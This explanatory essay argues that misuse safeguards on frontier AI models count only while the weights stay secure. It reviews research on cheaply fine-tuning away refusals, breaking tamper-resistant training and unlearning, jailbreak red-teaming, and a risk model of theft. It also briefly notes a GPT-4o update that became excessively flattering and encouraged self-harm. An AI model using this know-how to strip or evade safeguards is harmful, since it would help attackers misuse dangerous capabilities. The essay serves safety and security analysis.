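# Model weight security as a condition for relying on AI safeguards

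## What does it mean to credit a safeguard, and what are model weights?

Model weight security is the protection of a trained AI model against theft, leaks and other unauthorised copying. It matters for AI safety because some companies now offer the public models that they consider dangerous without protection. They justify this by pointing to safeguards against misuse, such as training the model to decline harmful requests, running other programs that block harmful answers, and closing the accounts of people who keep trying. Most of these safeguards work only on people who use the model through the company's own service, so someone with a copy of the model can avoid them.

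### Model weights and where the copies are

A language model computes an output from an input, such as a question, using numbers called weights. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, describes weights as numerical values that a model learns in training, from text that can run to trillions of tokens (roughly, word fragments). Training produces a set of files containing the weights. Anyone who has these files and knows the model's architecture, which specifies how the numbers fit together, can run the model.

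The companies with the strongest models mostly keep the weight files private. Customers type into a website or send requests through an API, which lets one program use another. The company's computers run the model and return the answer, so the customer never receives the weights.

Copies of the weights still accumulate inside the company. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares twelve companies' policies and gives some idea of where the copies are. Amazon's policy mentions the machines that train models, the machines that serve them to customers, temporary local copies for experiments, and checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights from partway through training. Anthropic's policy covers models that run in a partner's environment, such as a cloud company's data centre. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the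 American research organisation RAND, calls models in live use "prime targets" because serving customers means connecting the model to outside networks. It recommends basic precautions: encrypting the weights, limiting who can open them, and keeping them on secure servers and off people's own devices.

A thief also needs hardware to run the model. Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the size of their leading models, so this example assumes a trillion weights at one byte each. That is a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Running the model at a useful speed is harder, because all the weights should be in the memory of specialised chips at once. Nvidia's widely used H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights need at least thirteen chips, and each conversation needs some extra memory for its working data. Few hobbyists own that many, but plenty of companies do, and cloud providers rent them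 out. A setup of that size would serve a small group, and running thousands of copies at once would take far more chips.

A thief can make a stolen copy easier to handle by storing each weight less precisely, which shrinks the copy but usually lowers its quality. According to NTIA, altering a finished model also typically takes much less skill and computing power than training one from scratch.

### How a release decision works

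Developers of frontier models (the most capable models at any given time) typically take two steps in deciding whether to release one, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers. First, they test whether the model crosses a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company's policy calls for stronger protection. If it does, they add safeguards, test those too, and assess whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

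Nine of the twelve policies that METR compared set such thresholds. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has one for biology and chemistry called "High". A model reaches it when it can meaningfully help a novice (anyone with a basic technical background in the field) create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI's policy forbids deploying a model at that level until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk.

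The first step makes sense only with the safeguards removed, since a model that refuses to answer will seem unable to. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs some tests on both the finished model and a "helpful-only" version without the refusals. In a test of whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence operation by itself, the helpful-only version fell well short of the necessary skill and the finished version refused, so only the helpful-only result is evidence of what the model can do.

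OpenAI handles the problem differently and counts each refusal as a correct answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for what was then the company's most capable public model, shows how much this choice can change a result. One of its tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about the unwritten know-how and troubleshooting that go into making a biological threat. OpenAI set the bar at 80%, the score of an expert consensus. Astra scored 63.33% without the adjustment and 90.00% with refusals counted as correct. The higher figure is an upper bound, since Astra would presumably have got some of the refused questions wrong. Astra cleared the bar either way on a virology test and missed it either way on open-ended questions about laboratory protocols. With refusals counted as correct, it cleared the bar on three of the four tests, and OpenAI decided, as a precaution, to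 treat it as High.

OpenAI then released Astra because it judged the safeguards sufficient. Crediting a safeguard means counting its effect in such a judgment. For bioweapons, the reasoning is roughly that the model knows enough to help a novice make a known pathogen, but a single harmful answer would help only a little, because the work takes repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps. Somebody who keeps asking will run into refusals, then blocked answers, then perhaps a ban. The model is therefore less dangerous with its safeguards than without them, and the credit is that reduction in danger. Without the credit, OpenAI could not have released Astra under its own rule.

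This argument does not require perfect safeguards. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the protected version of Astra and found that the model refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. About one in six of the requests it should have refused therefore got some kind of answer. OpenAI relies on the friction adding up over a long project.

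Anthropic's 2026 releases relied even more heavily on safeguards. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. In June, it launched two products built on the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public, with safeguards that route most requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 went to vetted users, with some of those safeguards lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company went from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version in under three months. Anthropic had come to trust its safeguards more, while the models' abilities had not shrunk.

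OpenAI made a similar decision about hacking. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra meets the company's "Critical" threshold, the level above High. This means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections, then concluded that they reduced the risk enough.

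### Where the safeguards live

The Frontier Model Forum sorts safeguards by what they do, but grouping them by location is more useful when the concern is theft.

Some safeguards are in the weights themselves. The main one is refusal training, in which the developer changes the weights by showing the model examples of declining harmful requests or rewarding it for declining. Developers can also filter the training data, for example by removing documents about weapons, so that the model never learns from them. Filtering has limits, according to the Forum. Much of the knowledge in question is also useful for medicine or for defending computers, a model can piece together a dangerous answer from harmless material, and a user can supply the missing facts. Another method, unlearning, is meant to remove knowledge after training, but a modest amount of retraining may bring it back. Anyone who copies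 the weights also gets the effects of all these measures, but can train the refusals away.

Other safeguards run on the developer's servers. The best known are classifiers, which Anthropic describes as "separate AI systems" that detect likely misuse and stop the main model from responding. For Astra, OpenAI uses two layers. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches on biology or hacking, and a slower model then reads what the classifier flagged and blocks the dangerous answers. OpenAI also has a classifier that reads Astra's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing an answer, and holds back the text while a second check runs. This classifier is also a separate program, so a thief who takes only the weights does not get it.

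The same applies to some simpler measures. Anthropic puts safety instructions before each conversation on its website, and found that they improved Opus 5's handling of harmful requests. It also keeps 30 days of traffic on its strongest models so that it can spot attacks spread over many requests.

The rest of the safeguards are in the account system: identity checks, bans, and programmes that give vetted customers more access than the public. These can greatly change what the same model will do. When OpenAI asked Astra to write working demonstrations of security flaws, it completed 2.4% of the tasks under the standard settings and 92% under the settings for approved defenders.

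A few measures fit more than one category. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter set of refusals, which the company can switch on for accounts that look risky. The stricter behaviour is in the weights, but OpenAI decides when to switch it on, and someone who stole the weights would have little reason to do so.

### The product route and the theft route

An attacker can misuse a model in two ways when its developer keeps the weights private. On the product route, the attacker uses the developer's service and has to get past the safeguards. On the theft route, the attacker runs a stolen or leaked copy, which lacks most of the safeguards.

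Nearly all the evidence that developers publish about their safeguards concerns the product route. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that reliably defeat a model's safeguards across many harmful requests. They found none in more than 1,000 hours of work, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. This is decent evidence about people who use Anthropic's service, but it has no bearing on someone who runs the weights on rented chips with no classifier attached. Anthropic says the same model is behind both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so that person would not need to choose between the two products.

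Weights can get out in several ways. Outsiders can break in and copy them. Insiders and other people with legitimate access can leak them. NTIA cites the case of a language model that turned up online in 2023 after Meta shared it with researchers. Developers can also publish weights on purpose, as the French company Mistral did with Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

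Whether model weights are stolen or published, the result is much the same for whoever has a copy. The developer cannot take the copy back, monitor its use or close an account. But a developer that plans to publish knows this beforehand and can assess the model as though its server-side safeguards did not exist. A developer that keeps the weights private has counted those safeguards in its assessment, so a theft invalidates part of it, possibly without the developer noticing.

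The central claim is that safeguards count only while the developer alone holds the weights. METR states this almost without qualification, and several of the developers whose policies it compares agree. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, writes that its deployment safeguards are based on the assumption that nobody has breached its information security. Amazon cites the danger of someone removing or bypassing its guardrails as a reason to protect the weights. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, is a little more careful, writing that the effectiveness of refusals and monitoring is "generally contingent" on the models being securely in its possession.

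The claim needs the word "generally" because it is truer of some safeguards than of others. A classifier is useless against a stolen copy, but a thief still has to remove refusal training, and a fact that the model never learned is missing from the stolen copy too.

It also depends on who steals the weights. An employee who steals the files may have no way to run them. A state with its own weapons laboratories can get the chips, but it may gain little from the model if the danger is the one OpenAI uses to define the High threshold, which is the help a model gives novices. The same state might gain a great deal from Astra's hacking ability. Either thief could also pass the files to people the safeguards were meant to stop, or lose the files to them.

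## Which safeguards still work after the weights are taken?

Classifiers, account checks and usage logs stay on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to someone running a stolen copy of the model.

Some developers rely heavily on this layer. Defenders and attackers ask a model for many of the same things, so Anthropic chose not to block all cybersecurity work on Fable 5. Instead, it trained classifiers to sort such requests into four categories, from clearly dangerous to clearly harmless. Thieves could run a stolen copy without these classifiers, and they would have no obvious reason to add their own. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, have the same problem. A developer can publish filters along with the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) points out that anyone running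 the model can trivially disable them.

The developer also can't repair a stolen copy. When it discovers a new jailbreak in a model it controls, it can update its classifiers, retrain the model or withdraw it. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and the company went back to an earlier version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it published later that year, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A jailbreak that worked on a model when it was stolen will keep working on the stolen copy.

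Theft can also weaken the safeguards on the developer's own service. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), attackers may be able to use open-weight models to find flaws in similar closed models, which are harder to probe directly because the provider monitors their use. A stolen copy would suit this purpose better than a similar model, because the thief could test attacks against the same refusals that the developer's customers face, without risking an account ban. The attacks would still have to get past the classifiers on the real service.

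### Refusal training

Refusal training is stored in the weights, so a stolen copy still has it. The best evidence on what happens to it after a theft comes from open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one is in much the same position as a thief, with a full copy, no supervision and as many attempts as they like.

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was among the strongest of these models in April 2026. That month, researchers from several institutions, including Brown University and the Anthropic Fellows Program, compared it with closed models. Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* reports that they found its potentially dangerous abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The summary *Kimi K2.5* says that one tester then used under $500 of computing and about ten hours of work to cut the model's refusals from 100%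 to 5% while preserving its core abilities.

Removing a model's safety training has been cheap for years. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts that in 2023 Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200. Doing the same to Kimi K2.5, a far more capable model, cost only a few hundred dollars more. Other early work found that fine-tuning (training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples) can weaken refusals even when the examples are harmless. A thief who only wanted to adapt a model to an ordinary task might therefore weaken its refusals by accident.

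*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) made a much broader comparison, applying nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, with 40 trials for each pairing. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the model complied, and counted a result only if the model's score on a general-knowledge test fell by no more than a tenth. For every model, at least one attack raised the compliance score above 0.74.

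When Hossain and colleagues lifted the limit on how much ability a model could lose, some models complied with harmful requests but had lost much of the skill that would make their answers useful. An attacker can therefore damage a model's abilities through carelessness, but can apparently avoid this with care.

Most of the models in that comparison were small, with up to 8 billion weights. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) removed safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models ranging from half a billion to 405 billion weights. It found that this increased dangerous capabilities in biochemistry and hacking more in larger models, probably because they contain more dangerous knowledge for refusals to block. If so, removing safeguards from a stolen frontier model would produce the largest increase.

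Refusals are easy to remove because refusal training mostly changes when a model uses its knowledge and leaves the knowledge in place. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) note in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that attackers who fine-tune a model are often just removing its refusals, without teaching it anything new. For the same reason, a model can stay nearly as capable after its refusals are removed.

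Once one person has removed a model's refusals, others can use the stripped version without repeating the work. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel count thousands of "uncensored" variants on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and say that hundreds of stripped versions of gpt-oss have appeared since its release. If a thief passed on a stolen model, recipients could likewise get it with the refusals already removed.

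A thief might not need to remove the safeguards, because helpful-only test versions do not refuse harmful requests and some checkpoints may predate the refusal training. If a developer protects its finished model more carefully than its test versions, the more dangerous copy is easier to steal.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

An attacker with money could go further and train the model to be better at causing harm. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried this on gpt-oss-120b before the company released it. They simulated an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure and a seven-figure budget for chips, who could retrain the model extensively but not build a similar one from scratch. They also used OpenAI's own training methods, which most real attackers would lack.

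The team first cut the model's refusal rate on harmful requests to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on tests such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The team then trained one version for biology and another for hacking.

In biology, the retrained model improved a lot on some tests. On a test that required long written answers about the stages of making a biological threat, the version OpenAI planned to publish scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the experts' baseline of about 20%. The retrained model still fell short of the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the team had built training data for that skill. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of the company's four biology tests and lower on the other three. OpenAI had placed o3 below its High threshold.

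The hacking version barely improved. It did slightly better on professional-level capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into a system to find a hidden piece of text, but the difference was within the margin of error. On the more realistic simulated networks, neither it nor o3 solved anything without hints. Wallace and colleagues explain that the original model had never refused these hacking tasks, so there was no hidden skill for them to release. Most of its failures were also general, such as wasting time on slow commands and giving up too early on approaches that were working.

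According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal safety advisers reviewed the results and concluded that even the retrained model was below High in both fields. OpenAI then published the weights.

This test approximates what would happen if someone stole a model, and it can be applied to closed models. gpt-oss passed because its abilities were limited, and its safeguards did not count toward the result. GPT-6 Astra would fail even if the attacker retrained nothing, since OpenAI already treats it as High in biology and Critical in hacking. The weak hacking result is also an outdated guide to other models. gpt-oss did poorly at hacking because it did poorly on long tasks in general, and newer models such as Astra are much better at those.

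Few developers run such tests. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported one before release.

### Training meant to resist tampering

Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. One method, TAR, simulates attacks during training and rewards the model for still refusing afterwards. Another, SEAM, arranges the weights so that training the model on harmful material also ruins its general abilities. A third, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing when a dangerous topic comes up.

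Researchers usually measure these defences by how many training steps they withstand, where a step is one round of updates to the weights. Developers often report that their defences withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attack them, the best withstand several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues. The defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

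The gap probably comes from the choice of attacks. A defence trained against a narrow set of attacks may do little against others, and an attacker with the weights can try all of them. Hossain and colleagues tested five hardened variants of Llama 3, including TAR, and at least one attack succeeded against each. Without any fine-tuning, Kuo and colleagues raised the rate of harmful answers in models protected by TAR and SEAM from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

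Unlearning has a similar record. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that it obscures dangerous knowledge without removing it, and reports that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading methods. Even where unlearning works, a user may be able to supply the missing information in the prompt.

These methods may still stop someone who downloads a model out of curiosity and knows little about training. They are poorly suited to cases of theft, because people who can get weights out of a guarded company can probably find someone who knows how to fine-tune a model, and an insider may already know how.

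### Keeping dangerous material out of the training data

Filtering the training data is the safeguard most likely to still work after theft. Retraining cannot uncover knowledge the model never learned, so the attacker has to teach it to the model.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some with text related to biological threats and some without it. The strict version of the filter dropped every document that contained two or more telltale terms, which removed about 8% of the main training data. A looser version ran some of the flagged documents through a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

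Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the standard multiple-choice test of what the models knew, so the evaluation excluded items that other models could answer from the options alone. It also included a version in which the model could not compare the options, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance. Their performance on unrelated subjects did not decline.

The team then retrained the models on about 300 million tokens of threat-related scientific text, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models with other defences. Training on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

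This is the strongest result for any safeguard stored in the weights, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost very roughly $100 to rent. A state, or a criminal group with some money, could run the attack for much longer. Collecting the right training material may be harder than getting the computing power, although Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle that would be. A government weapons laboratory would have its own material to train on.

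Filtering can also be bypassed without any training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and gave the models a passage containing each answer. The filtered models did well because they could still read and reason. Adding circuit breaking helped against this, and the combination was the best defence overall, but nothing the team tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. Teaching the models false information about biological threats gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores.

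On the passage problem, O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model adds little if the information is easy to find, because a person could find it without the model. But companies worry most about help for novices, and a model that explains a difficult paper to a novice provides such help. A model that lacks knowledge of a field may also be bad at searching for the right paper, as people are. Casper and colleagues consider this plausible but knew of no direct test on large models.

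OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss achieved much less. The company removed some hazardous biosecurity material and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues trained both gpt-oss and o4-mini to stop refusing, then compared them. o4-mini is a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. The remaining half of the data may be all a large model needs. Wallace and colleagues read the result more hopefully, suggesting that an attacker who trained the model on more biology might not gain much quickly either.

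Casper and colleagues conclude from the mixed record that filtering works better on whole fields of science or engineering than on narrow topics, and that results depend on the details of the filter. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also treats filtering as more robust than other methods, but it calls the techniques for open-weight models immature overall.

Hacking is a harder case than biology, as Moonshot found with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model it announced in October 2026. During development, the company noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, a later stage where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both before publishing the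 weights and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot then measured the effect of the filtering on its own test, in which the model must write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. A version trained without the filtering solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the published version solved 81%. The filtering doubled the failure rate, but the published version is still very good at writing such attacks. The previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). One round of development therefore added several times more hacking ability than the filtering removed.

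This may be partly because Moonshot started late. K3.1 Pro appears to be built on K3, so its weights already contained whatever K3 had learned about security. The larger difficulty is that finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one, so a company that removed everything useful to an attacker would have a poor coding model to sell. The 81% also describes the model as published, and someone with the weights could train it on security tasks again.

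Closed developers also have a commercial reason not to filter out hacking skill, since they sell it to vetted customers. The skill therefore has to be in the weights, and anyone who steals them gets it too. Dangerous knowledge of biology might be handled differently. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could filter dangerous knowledge out of the model and keep it in a separate database open only to trusted users. Someone who stole only the weights would then get a model that knew less than the one those users had, though the developer would need to protect the database as well.

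### Safeguards compared

| Safeguard | Where it lives | Does it survive theft? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Developer's servers | No | Casper and colleagues: anyone running an open-weight model can trivially disable its filters |
| Monitoring, identity checks and bans | Developer's account system | No | The thief has no account and sends the developer no traffic |
| Jailbreak fixes and withdrawal | Developer's servers and later versions of the model | No | OpenAI could reverse its GPT-4o update but cannot recall gpt-oss |
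| Refusal training | Weights | Only until someone removes it | Kimi K2.5: refusals fell from 100% to 5% for under $500. Hossain and colleagues: all 21 models gave way with at most a 10% loss of ability |
| Tamper-resistant training | Weights | Briefly | Casper and colleagues: several hundred training steps at best in outside tests. Kuo and colleagues: harmful answers reached 16% to 96% without fine-tuning |
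| Unlearning | Weights | Rarely | *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*: ten unrelated examples can undo it |
| Filtering biology data | Weights, as missing knowledge | Partly | O'Brien and colleagues: resisted 10,000 steps, but failed when the attacker supplied the information. Wallace and colleagues: halving some biology data had little effect |
| Filtering hacking data | Weights, as weaker skill | Slightly | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 81% of exploit tasks solved, against 90.5% without the cuts |

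## How does the risk of theft limit the credit a safeguard can earn?

Most safeguards do little against a stolen copy of a model, so a developer that credits them with reducing risk is also relying on nobody managing to steal the weights.

### The two-route formula

Misuse risk here means the average number of catastrophes that people would cause with a model in a year. U is that risk if every would-be attacker had the model with no safeguards. The safeguards remove a share s of that risk when attackers must use the developer's service, and q is the chance that the weights reach people who would misuse them.

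With probability 1 − q, the weights stay where they are and the safeguards apply, which leaves a risk of (1 − s)U. With probability q, attackers have their own copy and the risk is U again. Adding the two routes gives:

Total risk = (1 − q)(1 − s)U + qU

The term (1 − q)(1 − s)U is the product-route risk, and qU is the theft-route risk. Better safeguards reduce only the product-route risk because s does not appear in qU, so even perfect safeguards leave a risk of qU.

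A safeguard's credit is the share of U it removes. Subtracting the total from U and dividing by U gives s(1 − q). Since s cannot be more than 1, the credit cannot be more than 1 − q. If the weights have a 5% chance of reaching attackers, the credit is at most 95%, however good the classifiers are.

This ceiling applies to safeguards that a thief leaves behind or can remove. Measures that still work on a stolen copy, such as filtering biology data out of the training set, lower U and so shrink both terms. Defences outside the model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, do the same.

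The formula also counts a stolen copy as being as dangerous as an unguarded model on the developer's own servers. This may overstate the danger, because some would-be attackers could not get the chips to run a copy. It may also understate it, because attackers can retrain a copy to suit their purpose, and one person with chips could sell access to others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that thieves lack developers' reputational, legal and commercial reasons to be careful.

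### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people a year try to cause a catastrophe with a model's help, and that each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding if the model has no safeguards. The expected number of catastrophes is then 0.1 a year, or one every ten years. Safeguards that stop 99% of these would reduce this to 0.001 a year, or one every thousand years.

A public leak would let anyone download the weights, giving all 100 attackers an unguarded model. If the yearly chance of such a leak is 5%, it adds 5% of 0.1, or 0.005. The total is then about 0.006, and five-sixths of it comes from the theft route.

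The table compares this case with others. For simplicity, it omits the factor of 1 − q on the product route, and this omission changes the totals by a few per cent at most.

| Safeguards stop | Yearly chance that attackers get the weights | Product-route risk | Theft-route risk | Total | Share of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 85% |
| 99% | 5% | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 94% |
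| 99.9% | 5% | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.0051 | 94.9% |
| 99% | 2.5% | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.0035 | 96.5% |
| 99% | 0.25% | 0.001 | 0.00025 | 0.00125 | 98.75% |

If a developer's safeguards already stop 99% of attacks, raising that to 99.9% would cut the total risk by 15%, while halving the chance of a leak would cut it by 42%. If the safeguards stop only 90%, improving them to 99% would cut the total risk by 60%, compared with 17% from halving the chance of a leak. As a rule of thumb, theft contributes more risk than safeguard failures whenever the chance of attackers getting the weights exceeds the share of attacks that get past the safeguards.

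Release decisions usually depend on whether the remaining risk is below some limit, and counting theft can put a model over it. If the limit in this example were 0.002 a year, the model would pass on its product-route risk of 0.001 but fail on its total risk of 0.006. Better safeguards could not bring the total under the limit, since even perfect ones would leave 0.005. With safeguards at 99%, the developer would have to reduce the chance of a leak to about 1% to meet the limit.

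The result also depends heavily on what a thief does with the files. Suppose that a theft happens in 5% of years, but these attackers get the weights in only one theft in 20, because the other thieves don't share the files. Then q is 0.25%, the theft route adds only 0.00025, and the safeguards keep most of their credit. How often thieves would pass the weights on depends on who they are. The calculation leaves out any harm the thieves do themselves.

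There is little evidence for choosing a value of q. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but such a short record cannot rule out a risk several times higher than the 5% risk in the example. If five companies each faced an 18% chance of theft every year for three years, there would still be about a 5% chance of no thefts. The record may also be incomplete, because people would probably notice a public leak but might never learn of a theft that the thief kept quiet.

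### Nobody can recall a stolen copy

A yearly figure understates the risk from the theft route, because a stolen copy remains available in later years. A 5% yearly chance of theft comes to about 14% over three years (1 − 0.95³), so by the third year the most credit the safeguards can earn for that model has dropped from 95% to about 86%. If we count each leak from the start of the year in which it happens, the theft route adds about 0.029 expected catastrophes over the three years, compared with 0.003 from the product route.

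When people reach a model through its developer's product, the developer can usually stop a failure once it knows about it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report of the same name, describes how contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform in April 2026 and got a key to Anthropic's models. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors never had access to the weights. If they had copied the weights, Anthropic could not have ended their access by cancelling a key.

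A stolen copy may become less dangerous over time as defenders fix the software flaws it can find, or as equally capable models become available. But a developer that trains several models a year has several sets of weights that could be stolen, and a thief could take more than one in a single break-in.

### Better safeguards can make theft more attractive

So far q has been a fixed number, but attackers can choose between the routes. Someone who can jailbreak the public service in an afternoon has no reason to break into a data centre. If the developer fixes the jailbreak, that person either gives up or looks for another route.

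According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company expects weight security to become harder over time, partly because it has been tightening legitimate access to its models' abilities. It checks customers more strictly, limits the option of having no data stored, and defends against distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the same abilities. Each measure makes it harder to use the model without safeguards, so stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison. Anthropic also expects weight security to become harder as new computing providers bring uneven security and models improve faster than defences.

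The worked example shows roughly how much substitution would cancel the benefit of better safeguards. Improving safeguards from 99% to 99.9% removes 0.0009 of product-route risk. If this also raised the yearly chance of a leak from 5% to 5.9%, total risk would stay the same. Improving them from 90% to 99% removes ten times as much risk, so the chance of a leak would have to rise from 5% to 14% to cancel the benefit. Substitution is therefore a bigger problem for a developer whose safeguards are already good.

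The effect is probably weak among the novices whom biology safeguards are mainly meant to stop, since few people who need a chatbot's help with laboratory work could break into Anthropic. It is probably stronger among rival companies and intelligence services, which have larger budgets and may want the model for its general abilities. Novices could still strengthen the effect indirectly, because if many people want an unguarded model and cannot get one through a jailbreak, a thief can charge more for a stolen copy and offer an insider a larger bribe.

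Weak safeguards would reduce the incentive to steal model weights, but only because attackers could get what they want without stealing them. A developer that expects attackers to turn to theft as safeguards improve has more reason to improve its security at the same time.

### Security in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear and aviation companies have long used safety cases. A safety case for an AI model has to state which safeguards it relies on and why, so security should appear in it, either as a claim with evidence or as an assumption.

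Some safety cases do not credit safeguards at all. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an argument that a model is not capable enough to add much to the risk of cyberattacks, "even absent any safeguards". A thief would gain little from such a model, so most of the argument still holds after a theft. The exception is the part about new kinds of attack, which the developer cannot test for in advance. Under the template, the developer monitors for these after release and takes the system offline if the risk becomes too high. Goemans and colleagues note that this does not work for an open-source model, and it would not work for a stolen one either.

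Developers can no longer argue that their strongest models lack dangerous abilities. When developers can't make that argument, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls for a safety case based on the measures that keep attackers from using those abilities.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote such a case for an imaginary developer. The developer hires people to get harmful requests past the safeguards and records how long it takes them. It then estimates how much this delay would reduce an attacker's chance of success. In slightly simplified notation, the central equation is:

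P_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = P_unguarded(r/Q)

Here P is the chance of success after a given amount of time, r is the number of harmful requests the attacker has had answered, Q is the number an attacker would make per day with an unguarded model, and E(r) is the extra time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards. Suppose an attack needs 300 requests, which would take 30 days without safeguards, and evading the safeguards takes another 60 days. The attacker then needs 90 days to reach the chance of success that an unguarded model would give after 30. The safeguards reduce risk because many people would give up before then.

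With a stolen copy, E(r) is close to zero once someone has removed the refusals, so the attacker is back to 30 days.

Clymer and colleagues also simulate a similar failure, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to pass the limit because attacks take time to carry out. The developer has committed to improving the safeguards or restricting access within one month, well before the risk would pass the limit. After a theft, the developer could not restrict access to the stolen copy, so the risk would pass the limit after three months and stay above it, however quickly the developer responded.

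The structure of the written argument makes the risk of theft easy to miss. The argument depends on the claims that the only serious danger is help for novices (people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000), that the safeguards keep this danger low while they are in place, and that they will stay in place. The claim that the safeguards work has eleven sub-claims, with evidence on matters as specific as how the developer pays its testers, but the claim that they will stay in place has none. Its support is the developer's own procedures and a judgement that nobody outside the company seems "likely to be motivated and capable of removing safeguards". Someone who stole the model's weights would be such a person. The omission is understandable in an example about safeguards on a developer's service, but a real developer that copied the argument would need evidence about security.

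Safeguards can also lapse without theft. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biology were off for all traffic from the vendors that supply human feedback on its models. That traffic included about 133 million exchanges from about 50,000 people, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the log of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. Still, a safety case that assumed the classifiers would stay on would have been wrong for those eleven months.

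The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* covers "access safeguards", which are meant to keep attackers from reaching the system at all, but explicitly excludes measures against model theft. It advises developers to state which attackers they have in mind and what they are assuming. A developer could therefore state the assumption that nobody will steal the weights, but the accompanying template for developers would not require evidence that this is likely.

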